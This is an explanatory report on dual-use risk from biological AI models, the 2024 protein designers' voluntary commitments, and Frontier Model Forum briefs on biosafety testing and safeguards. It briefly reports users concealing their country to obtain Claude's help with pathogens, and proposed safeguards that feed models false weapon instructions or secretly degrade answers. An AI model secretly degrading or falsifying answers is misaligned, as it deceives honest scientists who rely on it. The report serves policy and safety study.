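# Responsible innovation consortia and developer-led guidance for dual-use biological AI research

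## Biological AI models, dual-use risk and responsible innovation

Biological AI models learn mainly from biological data, such as gene sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements, to predict or design biological molecules and systems. They are also called "biological design tools" or "AI-enabled biological tools". Scientists use them to look for drugs, interpret mutations and improve vaccines. Some of the same abilities could help someone make a toxin or a pathogen more dangerous. In response, developers, companies and non-profit bodies have signed pledges, founded consortia and written guidance and teaching materials. Most of these efforts are voluntary.

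### What the models take in and put out

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. Its developers trained it on about 200,000 proteins whose structures researchers had determined experimentally, according to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a technical assessment by a committee of the US National Academies. Other protein models work in the opposite direction. A user of RFdiffusion can specify a target for the protein to bind to, and the model generates a new structure to fit. Another model, ProteinMPNN, then selects amino acids that should fold into that structure.

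Genome models work on DNA, which biologists write as a string of four letters. The Arc Institute, a research institute in California, and the chip company NVIDIA trained Evo 2 on about nine trillion of these letters, drawn from every domain of life. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2 learns the patterns evolution has left in DNA by predicting the next letter of a genome, as a language model predicts the next word. Given a stretch of DNA, it can write new DNA or estimate how much a mutation is likely to matter. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a progress note from the developers, describes both uses. One group used the model to score variants of a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease and found that the scores reflected each variant's likely contribution to risk.

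Researchers used the model's writing ability to design bacteriophages, or phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They first fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. This dataset held thousands of genomes of phages resembling ΦX174, a small and well-studied phage. The team tested 285 of the resulting designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working phages that attacked the intended bacteria.

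Frontier language models are the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude, GPT and Gemini. They work mostly with text and code, and their developers can train them to decline dangerous requests. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) point out that this method carries over poorly to biology, because a protein or genome model processes sequences and structures without representing the user's intent, and so has no basis for refusing a request. Developers of biological models therefore need other safeguards against misuse. They can leave hazardous data out of the training set (data exclusion), restrict access to vetted users (managed access) or filter the model's outputs. The Evo 2 team excluded data on viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and confirmed that this made the model perform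 worse on human viruses.

Language models and biological AI models are increasingly used together. Language models can operate biological tools for a user, and Chan and colleagues cite new proteins that Claude designed autonomously and laboratory tests validated.

### Open weights and the step from file to molecule

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify the model. Evo 2 has open weights, and Arc Institute counts more than 100,000 downloads from one model-sharing site alone. Outside teams have since applied the model to farm animal genetics and to the three-dimensional folding of genomes. However, in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra explains that developers can no longer enforce safety controls after such a release, and that users can customise the model for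 good or harmful ends. Published weights also cannot be recalled, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can close an account or repair a flaw.

A biological threat designed with an AI model exists only once someone has produced the physical agent. The National Academies committee contrasted this with deepfakes and misinformation, where the digital product can do harm by itself. Biologists describe their work as a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and the committee judged that AI helps most with ideas and design. Building and testing usually mean ordering synthetic DNA from a company, putting it into cells and seeing whether the result behaves as predicted, which it often does not.

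In synthesis screening, makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a War on the Rocks commentary by a bioengineering researcher, favors checking at this step because laboratories everywhere use the same cells and enzymes for ordinary work, so only the DNA order points to a particular type of virus. AI also makes screening harder, because screening has relied heavily on resemblance to known hazardous sequences, and protein-design models can produce molecules that keep a function while sharing little of the original sequence. In the issue of *Science* that carried the phage study in August 2026, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called for legally required screening in place of voluntary safeguards, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the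 lab* (2026).

### Dual-use research

Dual-use research has good aims, but its results could also be used to cause harm. Much of biology is dual-use. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine.

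Because the broad definition covers so much, US policy has long singled out a narrower class, dual-use research of concern, which "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues propose applying that experience to AI. They want developers to test what a model can do before releasing it, without tying the test to a list of named pathogens, since such lists miss new threats. They would start with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because a transmissible pathogen, unlike a toxin, can keep spreading beyond the people first exposed.

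Good and bad purposes are hard to tell apart from the outside. War on the Rocks reports that in five cases Anthropic made public, people seeking Claude's help to enhance pathogens or toxins had concealed which country they were in. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* adds that the people in Anthropic's September 2026 report were working scientists, and that Anthropic did not claim they intended harm.

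### The dispute over the size of the risk

People who worry about misuse expect AI to lower the barrier to causing harm, raise the ceiling on that harm, or both. A lower barrier would let someone with little training do what used to take an expert. The usual word for this is uplift, the improvement in a person's performance of a task from using an AI model. A higher ceiling would let an expert make something worse than existing methods allow. Language models mainly affect the barrier and biological models mainly affect the ceiling, although a chatbot that runs a protein-design tool would affect both. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an early attempt to separate the risks of the two kinds of model, described those risks as still largely speculative.

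Pannu and colleagues think current trends justify testing now. Biological models have improved quickly, language models are making them easier to use, and automated laboratories that customers rent remotely reduce the hands-on work. But when they listed AI capabilities that would correspond to recognised categories of dual-use research, they found that researchers had fully realised and validated only one. Jason Hausenloy of the non-profit Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that the next year could bring a major disruption or even a society-scale bioweapon incident. No measurement yet supports a forecast with so short a timetable.

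Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the published evidence and found it limited. They argue that because causing an outbreak takes several steps (an idea, a sequence, a living agent, testing and release), help with one step may change little if the others still stop the attacker. They also examined four studies of language models. In the first, small groups of students used chatbots, but there was no comparison group using only the internet. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 both made that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant gain. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but without enough detail for outsiders to judge the result.

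Peppin and colleagues knew of no case in which misuse of biological models had caused real-world harm. The tools still failed at some core tasks, depended on scarce and expensive data, and needed skilled users with well-equipped laboratories. The researchers concluded that harm was a future risk rather than an immediate one, but that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

The review's findings on language models are now dated. Chan and colleagues summarise newer trials, whose results differ by type of task. In a randomised study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory tasks, though novices with access made modestly better progress on intermediate steps. On eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Uplift is therefore well supported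 for computer-based tasks but unproven for laboratory work. The laboratory result is provisional, because stronger models have since replaced those in the trial, and some researchers argue that their colleagues overestimate the protection that the need for hands-on know-how provides.

None of those trials measured what a biological model adds. The National Academies committee noted "a distinct lack of empirical data", so it assessed which tasks the tools could perform. Existing tools could design or redesign toxins, a threat the committee expected to stay local. They might also predict a few specific features related to a pathogen's virulence, but the data were too poor and the biology too complex for much more. No available tool could design a virus from scratch.

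The phages have made that last finding partly out of date. They are complete, working viruses that did not exist before, but they are a modest case because they have only 11 genes, were based on a known phage and infect a bacterium. According to War on the Rocks, only designs at least 92 percent identical to an existing virus survived. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen that experiments then validated. The committee expected its judgement to date, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy, which names in advance the developments that should prompt a new assessment. One of its examples was a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. One success in 18 attempts is hardly predictable, but it is close enough to that trigger that the 2025 assessment cannot settle the question for 2026.

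Researchers who are concerned about the risks of biological AI and those who are sceptical of them agree on where to focus. Peppin and colleagues want attention to shift from general chatbots to models built for biology, and Pannu and colleagues want scrutiny of the few capabilities with the worst possible consequences. The two sides disagree about how much to do before better evidence is available.

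### Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation, one answer to that problem, means anticipating a technology's effects, consulting the people it affects and changing course while development is still under way. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) set out a framework for it with four parts: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. They developed the framework partly through a British research project on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Suppose a university laboratory has built a model that designs proteins to bind any target a user names, and plans to publish the weights.

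Anticipation means asking early what could happen, including what nobody intends. The laboratory would consider whether its model could help with a toxin as readily as with a drug, and what outsiders could make it do by fine-tuning it. It might run a capability evaluation, a test of whether the model can perform a task that bears on risk. Before release, it would write a risk assessment, a judgement of how someone could misuse the model.

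Reflexivity means that developers examine their own assumptions, interests and gaps in knowledge, state them openly, and ask how far these have shaped the plan. Developers may assume that open release is always best for science, and their careers may depend on downloads and citations. A team of protein chemists may also know very little about biosecurity.

Inclusion brings in people from outside the laboratory who have a stake in the work. Biosecurity specialists are the obvious choice, but others include the companies that would receive the DNA orders, patients who might benefit, and scientists in poorer countries who may be able to use the model only if it is free to download. These groups will not all want the same thing. For example, managed access could reassure the specialists but shut out some of the scientists.

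Responsiveness is the ability to act on what the laboratory has learned. The laboratory could retrain the model without certain data, limit the strongest version to vetted users, or postpone the release. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can do much of this after launch. A developer that releases the weights openly has to do nearly all of it before publication, so consultation that starts afterwards is too late to change anything important.

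### Pledges, consortia, guidance, standards and laws

Developers and governments can use several instruments to get others to work this way. These instruments differ in who writes them and what happens to people who break them.

| Instrument | Who writes it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The people or organisations that sign it | Criticism and loss of reputation |
| Consortium rules | The member organisations, jointly | Whatever the membership terms provide, up to expulsion |
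| Guidance | Developers, outside experts or a public body | Nothing directly |
| Technical standard | A standards body, through expert committees | A failed audit, or a lost certificate or contract |
| Law | A legislature, or a government using its legal powers | Fines, orders or prosecution |

A consortium is a standing body through which several organisations pool money, information or rule-making, so a single consortium may draft a pledge, publish guidance and propose a standard. Guidance is developer-led when the people who build the models write it or help to write it, and follow it by choice. Voluntary rules can later become binding if a funder makes guidance a condition of its grants or a law requires compliance with a standard.

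Pannu and colleagues, two of whom are signatories, report that more than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological models, have pledged to evaluate AI systems for safety and security concerns before release. The pledge is quite specific but not enforceable. Law has more force, but its coverage of biological models has been incomplete. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained primarily on biological sequence data if the training used more than 10²³ computing operations, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act governs general-purpose models with systemic risk but exempts models used exclusively for scientific research. A university's protein-design model can fall outside both, which leaves its release largely to its developers' judgement.

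## The protein designers' commitments of 2024

Protein designers made the pledge that Pannu and colleagues described, to evaluate AI systems before release. They published it on 8 March 2024 in *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments*, a statement that combines a set of shared values with ten voluntary commitments. The commitments cover, among other things, where signatories buy DNA and what they do before releasing a model. The signatories include developers of several of the best-known biological AI models.

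### The Seattle summit and the drafting

The University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, which David Baker directs, held a summit on AI safety in Seattle on 25 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* lists among the guests academics, companies, funders, the White House science office, and specialists in cybersecurity, DNA synthesis and emergency response. The institute promised afterwards to help write voluntary guidelines for researchers. Ian Haydon, its head of communications, told GeekWire (2024) that the organisers had explicitly modelled the summit on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up guidelines for recombinant DNA.

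The summit's recommendations included screening and logging every synthesised genetic sequence. In *Protein design meets biosecurity*, an editorial in *Science*, Baker and Church (2024) argued for both because screening alone could miss a protein designed from scratch. A log would let investigators trace a new threat back to the people who ordered its DNA, and knowing that the log existed might deter some people from trying to create one. The records would be opened only in an emergency. The statement released six weeks later included screening but not logging.

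Ten people drafted the statement. Two of them, Jeffrey Gray of Johns Hopkins University and Alexander Rives, whose team built the ESM family of protein models, also signed it as developers. The rest included specialists in policy, ethics, communications and philanthropy. The organisers announced the statement in Boston at a conference of Rosetta Commons, a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develop and use shared software for designing biomolecules.

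### Who signed

On the day of the launch, Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024) reported more than 90 signatories. About a week later, Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* reported 154 scientists from 28 countries. That figure probably combines signatories with supporters, because Rosetta Commons included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had signed as a supporter. Only active developers of AI for predicting or designing biomolecules could become signatories, while anyone could join the separate list of supporters. By 24 April 2025, the list of signatories alone had 186 names.

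Baker, Church and Frances Arnold, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, signed. So did Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, who led the work on Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2. Other signers came from companies such as Profluent and Cradle, and several came from Chinese universities. Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signers. A company spokesperson pointed GeekWire to Google's own AI principles and to the outside experts it had consulted before releasing AlphaFold. Two people from Google DeepMind had signed by April 2025.

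The signatories all signed as individuals. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* says that a signature does not imply endorsement by the signatory's institution. But a university or company often controls the model, the computers and the decision to publish. A signatory who changes jobs takes the commitment along, while the model may stay with the former employer.

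### What the signatories promised

Each commitment is a single sentence, followed by optional examples of how to carry it out. Signatories are to act "in ways that are appropriate for them", so two laboratories could do very different things and both claim to comply. The organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce the commitments, so outsiders would have to check compliance from what they can see.

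In the first two commitments, signatories agree to work for the benefit of society, avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse, and support preparations for outbreaks and other emergencies. An outsider could see whether a signatory had worked on a vaccine or joined an outbreak response. Restraint is much harder to verify, because a project that someone decided against usually leaves no public trace. A scientist could also defend almost any protein-design project as beneficial overall.

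Under commitments 3 and 4, signatories will buy synthetic DNA only from providers that demonstrate industry-standard screening, and they will support better screening methods. The purchasing commitment is in principle the easiest of the ten to check, because an auditor would need only a laboratory's invoices and a list of companies that screen. The drafters suggested creating such a list and making screening a condition of publication, which would give journals a reason to ask about suppliers. Without these steps, outsiders have to rely on whichever suppliers scientists name in their papers.

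The promise covers only a signatory's own DNA purchases, so even perfect compliance would leave gaps. Someone who downloads a signatory's model can order DNA from anyone. A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can make its own, which is why Baker and Church wanted screening and logging extended to those machines. Support for better screening is visible when it leads to published work, such as a joint test of screening software that involved Horvitz and another signatory at Microsoft.

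Commitments 5 and 6 cover evaluation. Signatories will "continuously evaluate the capabilities" of their software, try to identify and mitigate "all meaningful safety and security risks", and help improve the methods for doing so. Pannu and colleagues highlighted testing before release, which appears in the optional examples and the statement's values but not in the wording of either commitment. In the values, signatories accept a duty to assess and mitigate risks before sharing software widely.

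An outsider can check an evaluation only if the developer publishes it. *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI)* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), a comment to the US government from members of Rosetta Commons, describes how Rives's company EvolutionaryScale filtered the training data for its model ESM3 and tested the result. For the version it released openly, the company removed sequences unique to viruses and sequences from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It then compared this version with an unfiltered one that it had kept private, including on a test of predicting how mutations affect viruses. When a paper contains no such account, other scientists cannot tell whether the developers found no problems or did not look for any.

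Commitment 5 also covers limits on release. Its examples include resolving meaningful risks before release and restricting a model when its developers cannot resolve them. But the commitment does not define "meaningful" or name a level of risk at which release should stop. It also calls for developers to disclose unresolved risks to "appropriate audiences", which need not include the public. Discretion is reasonable because a detailed description of a dangerous capability could help someone use it. But it often leaves outsiders unable to judge whether the risk justified restricting a model, or whether an open model should have been restricted.

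The remaining commitments are meant to sustain the others. Signatories will review capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings, report concerning research practices, communicate the benefits and risks of their work, and revise the commitments as needed. Communication and revision are easy to check because papers and the statement are public. Meetings can be only partly checked, since organisers may not announce a secure one. Reporting is almost impossible to check because the drafters mentioned "appropriate authorities" without naming any, and such reports are usually confidential. A lack of known reports could mean that signatories saw no concerning practices or that they didn't report them.

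### A duty to assess and a presumption of openness

The signatories committed to assessing their models, but they put openness first. Decisions about release "should start with the guiding principle of scientific openness" and be informed by risk assessments. Developers should limit access when they have identified a meaningful risk that remains unresolved, and they should judge that risk against those that already exist. The signatories also warned against using safety as "an unjustified excuse to limit open science".

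In practice, this puts the burden of proof on those who would withhold or restrict a model. Suppose a university laboratory has a model that designs proteins to bind any target a user names. If careful testing shows that the model can design a potent toxin that existing tools cannot, the laboratory should withhold it or restrict access. If the testing is brief and inconclusive, the laboratory has identified no meaningful risk and can publish. A laboratory that tests less is therefore freer to release its model. Only the duty to assess risk counteracts this, and each signatory decides how much assessment is appropriate. Once the weights are public, the continuous evaluation that commitment 5 requires can help only with the laboratory's next model.

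The signatories emphasized openness at a time when, as Curtis and colleagues recount, some researchers suspected companies of citing biosecurity to protect commercial interests. Google DeepMind had withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, a model that predicts the effects of mutations, to prevent unsafe uses. Two months after the protein designers' statement, *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3 without the model's code or weights. Scientists protested in an open letter, and a Google DeepMind employee then announced that the weights would follow within six months. This made the critics doubt the company's reasons for withholding them. In a small survey of the Rosetta community, most respondents found past security justifications for limiting access unconvincing.

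Limiting access is also harder for an academic group than for a large company. Curtis and colleagues warn that a small group may be unable to run a system for checking users, so requiring one could leave the model available to nobody. Many later advances also depended on scientists altering a published model's inner workings, which they cannot do through a web server. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) extends the concern to researchers in poorer settings. These are strong reasons to keep most models open, but developers still have to decide which few to restrict, and the commitments offer little help with that.

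### The 2025 workshop and its aftermath

Haydon called implementation "the next and most important step" when the statement came out. Rosetta Commons appointed Samuel Curtis, one of the statement's drafters, as a biosecurity fellow to work on implementation. According to Rosetta Commons (2024), Curtis was to visit member laboratories, lead discussions of the statement and collect scientists' views. The money came from the consortium's software licensing income and two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and Open Philanthropy. Curtis also ran biosecurity sessions at the consortium's conferences in Washington in August 2024 and Copenhagen that November.

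The fellowship ended with the Responsible Biodesign Workshop, held in Washington on 10 January 2025 to help put the commitments into practice. Rosetta Commons (2025) reports about 40 participants in person and about 80 others, who apparently joined online. They came from software development, biosecurity policy and related fields. The workshop opened with a presentation of the statement. Rosetta Commons' *Biodesign in Focus* (2025) lists four sessions, on the biosecurity landscape, the use of design tools in preparing for pandemics, regulation at the point where digital designs become physical, and how to carry out the commitments.

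In June 2025, Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, published the Recommended Actions that came out of the meeting. Five of the statement's ten drafters were among the twelve authors. They addressed scientists, policy practitioners and funders, and concentrated on three areas:

- making DNA synthesis screening work against AI-designed sequences
- assessing the risks and benefits of particular design capabilities
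- creating forums where scientists and policy practitioners can keep meeting

These areas build on the commitments to improve screening, develop better evaluations and hold regular meetings. Most of this work is for the community to do together and for funders to pay for. An individual developer would still need a way to decide whether a risk was serious enough to stop a model's release.

There are few public signs of follow-up after that. Rosetta Commons (2025) advertised for a second biosecurity fellow in June 2025 and left the new fellow to set the agenda. The Institute for Protein Design's standing page on the subject, *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, still directs readers to the 2024 commitments and mentions no revision. In June 2026, Rosetta Commons described the debate over openness and safeguards without mentioning the commitments. The recent items on its news page, *Advancing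 biomolecular science through open collaboration*, run to mid-November 2026 and cover software, training and conferences.

The signatories do not appear to have published a revised text or progress report. They promised revision only "as needed", so leaving the text unchanged is not a breach. But AI capabilities have changed a great deal since March 2024, and a reader would expect at least a published decision that the old wording still suffices. The signatories may also have held secure meetings without announcing them. Outsiders cannot find out, which is a weakness in a promise meant to build public trust.

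### The case against relying on voluntary assessment

*AI and biosecurity*, a policy article that Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues published in *Science* in August 2024, was the most direct challenge to the commitments. They largely approved of the commitments, calling the statement a crucial first step, and two of them had signed it as supporters. But they pointed out that some research is risky enough to need formal review before it goes ahead, and that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary agreements alone to protect people in medical experiments or contain live Ebola virus. They expected voluntary assessment of biological models to fall short because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers lack expertise in biosecurity, and there is no standard way to evaluate risk.

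The signatories do not seem to have replied as a group. The closest thing to a reply is the December 2024 comment by Curtis and colleagues, which cites the article. Gray endorsed the comment, but it is not an official position of Rosetta Commons and does not represent the views of everyone who signed the statement.

Pressure to publish matters because assessment takes time. A laboratory that tests its model carefully may publish later than a rival that does not, and the commitments do nothing to compensate it. Bloomfield and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Curtis and colleagues knew of four cases in which developers had assessed their models or tried to reduce the risks: Evo, AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Protein Set Transformer, a model of viral genomes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Some developers evidently resist the pressure, but these four examples don't show how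 many give in to it.

These cases are also weak evidence of the statement's influence. Evo's developers had already left out viruses that infect eukaryotes when they described the model in February 2024, before the statement appeared. Google DeepMind assessed AlphaFold 3 even though its researchers were not early signers. People who already cared about misuse may simply have been more likely both to sign the statement and to assess their models.

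Curtis and colleagues accept that incentives matter. They suggest that funders favour projects which include an evaluation of possible misuse, and that researchers commit to an evaluation plan before building a model. In the cases they knew of, developers seem to have started evaluating only after the main training run. By that point a team has spent much of its budget and has a finished model it wants to publish, so it has more to lose from an unwelcome result.

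The argument about expertise is that protein designers know what their models can do, but may not know how someone would try to turn a design into a weapon. Curtis and colleagues answer that policy-makers need the designers' technical knowledge. They also note that most survey respondents felt able to judge the risks of their own work, though confidence is weak evidence of ability. In the same comment, they write that a good evaluation depends on knowing who might misuse a model, with what resources and why, and they consider that assessment beyond their purview. This supports the critics on an important part of the argument about expertise.

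Developers can get such expertise without a law. Google DeepMind interviewed specialists in virology, DNA synthesis and national security before it released AlphaFold 3, and the Wisconsin team asked independent experts to consider the impact of its model. A lack of expertise is therefore a good argument for outside review, but a weaker argument for requiring it by law. The case for a requirement depends more on developers who would never ask for help.

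The two sides agree about the facts on the third point. Curtis and colleagues found no common method for evaluating biological models and no developer who had decided in advance what result would require safeguards. They doubt that one method could work for all models. RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, for instance, do such different jobs that a test designed for one would not suit the other. Useful and harmful abilities also overlap. A model that predicts how strongly a protein binds to ACE2, the receptor through which the COVID-19 virus enters human cells, could help someone anticipate a dangerous variant or design a treatment.

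Without a standard test, each laboratory chooses its own and decides what counts as passing. This seriously weakens voluntary assessment, and it would also hamper a compulsory system, because officials would have no agreed test to impose. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted a government agency to develop a regularly updated set of tests with the US AI Safety Institute and to fix the thresholds in advance. Where a direct test would be dangerous, evaluators could use a harmless substitute, such as checking whether an AI-run robot could make a benign pathogen without help.

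The proposal would cover only two kinds of model. The first is models trained on very large amounts of biological data using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a thousand times the threshold for biological models in the 2023 executive order. The second is models that used less computing but learned from especially sensitive data, such as new measurements linking viral genes to the ability to spread. The rules would apply to companies as well as to publicly funded laboratories. Like the signatories, officials would start from a presumption of openness, but an independent body rather than the developer would decide whether the evidence was strong enough to override it.

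Curtis and colleagues object to using computing power as a measure of risk. GEMME, one of the most effective models for predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, takes minutes to train on an ordinary laptop. A threshold based on computing power would miss it, however low officials set the figure. The category for sensitive data partly answers this objection, if someone can identify which data are sensitive. That was still unsettled in February 2026, when Pannu and other researchers published a further paper in *Science* calling for controls on a narrow band of new pathogen data. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reports Pannu's view that no framework backed by experts yet identified the risky datasets, which left developers to make their own choices. The researchers also warned in *Science* that developers sometimes released new biological models without basic safety assessments.

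Control over data matters because others can undo a developer's precautions. Within weeks of Evo's release, scientists had fine-tuned its published weights on data from viruses that infect humans, the kind of data its developers had left out. Those viruses were benign, but Bloomfield and colleagues took the episode as evidence that oversight must consider what others could do with a model after release.

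Some leading signatories prefer legal controls on DNA synthesis instead. Baker and Church warned in 2024 that overly restrictive AI rules could slow protein design, and Curtis and colleagues also gave priority to synthesis screening. In June 2026 Baker joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports. The letter, which appears in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, also calls for a law requiring providers to log orders so that investigators can trace threats that screening misses. The drafters had left logging out of the voluntary commitments.

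Bloomfield and colleagues also want compulsory screening at the point of synthesis, but do not think it is enough. Skilled people can make short strands of DNA themselves and join them together without placing an order that a company would recognise as dangerous. For that reason, Bloomfield and colleagues also want the few most advanced models to be reviewed before release.

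## Company consortia and international forums

The protein designers signed their commitments as individuals and relied on Rosetta Commons and their own laboratories to carry them out. Four companies that build frontier language models, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded a standing body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, runs the AIxBio Global Forum, where a wider group of scientists, policy specialists and companies meets. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with large contributions from AI companies.

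### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum had the same six members in June 2026, its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Membership is open to companies able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. A company that builds only protein or genome models therefore cannot qualify, however powerful those models are.

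To join the Frontier Model Forum, applicants must show a record of safety work. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, they must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, have review processes that can delay or suspend a release, and support outside research. They must also promise to take part in the Forum's activities and fund it for at least three years. The page mentions no audits, fines or procedure for expelling a member whose standards later slip.

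Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal year 2024 and $3 million for fiscal year 2025. Each member has one board seat, and at least four of the six directors work in policy or public affairs. No university, government or outside biosecurity organisation has a seat. The Forum is a trade association under US tax law. It has a policy against lobbying but comments on government proposals, including one in December 2024 on the safety of chemical and biological AI models.

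The Frontier Model Forum's AI-Bio workstream holds bi-monthly meetings of company staff and outside specialists. They discuss how someone might misuse a model, how to test for that, and what a company should do about the results. According to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page, the workstream will release material only after experts have reviewed it, because published details could help an attacker. Its main public products are short papers called issue briefs, which describe practices and make non-binding recommendations.

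### Five briefs on biology

In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum published a classification of biological safety tests that covers three main methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can repeat on many models. In a red-team exercise, people act as attackers and try to get harmful help from a model. A controlled study measures uplift by comparing how people perform with and without the model.

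The Forum also sorted tests by subject: scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to automate steps of the work. It divided hazardous knowledge by stages of an attack, from the first idea through design, acquisition and building to release. An appendix lists 18 public sources on such tests, of which twelve involve benchmarks and six involve a controlled study. The classification covers only language models.

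Three months later the Forum turned to what companies should disclose about their results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels:

- The public should learn the research question, the method in outline, the main findings and the study's limitations.
- Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, should also see the full threat model and detailed methods.
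- Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets should go only to those who need them, such as the model's developer.

The experts disagreed in particular about whether companies should publish how evaluators had strengthened a model before testing it. Evaluators often fine-tune a model or give it extra tools, because a poor score could otherwise mean that they hadn't tried hard enough. Many of the experts wanted companies to publish these methods, but the Forum found too little agreement and put even a general description of them in the middle tier. It suggested that companies might publish an estimate of the hours spent.

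Some experts also argued that a company should disclose more when it claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, since others need to check the claim. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the company may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. There is a sound security reason for this, but it leaves outsiders with the least evidence about the most dangerous models, when they would most want to know whether the company had responded adequately. The tiers would also allow companies to keep the detailed methods of uplift studies from the public. Peppin and colleagues had already found that Anthropic's report of "minor uplift" gave too little detail to judge.

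The third brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, appeared in May 2025. A threshold is a preset point at which a developer must examine a model more closely or strengthen its safeguards. Developers could base thresholds on computing power, which had the weaknesses Curtis and colleagues had pointed out, or on the probability of harm, which is the real concern but very hard to estimate. Most companies had based theirs on what a model can do or what a malicious user could achieve with it.

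The Forum found that all six members used a version of the same threshold, which it calls "non-expert uplift". A model crosses this threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The versions differed in which people they covered and in the baseline they used for comparison.

| Company, May 2025 | Whom the model would help | Compared with |
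|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who are not subject experts | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or technical background | Online resources as of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | Not stated in the threshold |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Other public research and tools |
| Microsoft | Low-skilled people at the top risk level, more skilled people at lower levels | Not stated in the threshold |
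| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

Whether a model appears to add significant help can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose each year's model helps a novice slightly more than the last. If a company always compares its new model with what is currently available, the added help may look small every time, even as the total becomes dangerous. Comparing it with the tools available in a fixed year prevents this, but that comparison grows less realistic as other tools improve. The Forum did not settle which comparison to use. It also left "significant" undefined, so two companies could reach different decisions from the same result.

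The Forum recommends that companies use the threshold to decide whether to assess a model further or add safeguards. Crossing it does not oblige a company to withhold the model. The Forum also advises companies to use several tests, because one result is rarely conclusive, but it could not say which combination would be enough.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) groups safeguards by what they do. Some limit what a model knows, for instance by filtering its training data. Others monitor requests and answers, control who may use the model, or train it to refuse harmful requests. The last group covers ways AI developers can support defences elsewhere, such as sharing warnings with companies that screen DNA orders.

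Some of the safeguards the Forum listed are experimental and risky. One trains a model on false but plausible instructions for making a weapon, so that an attacker who follows them fails. Another slows or degrades the answers to a suspicious user without telling them. Either could mislead an honest scientist. The Forum did not rank the safeguards or recommend a combination, because researchers were still working out how well each one resists attack.

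Developers of biological AI models widely used access controls and were increasingly filtering data. Training models to refuse requests and monitoring their use were common for language models but existed only in theory for biological models. One difficulty is defining a dangerous output when the output is a protein sequence.

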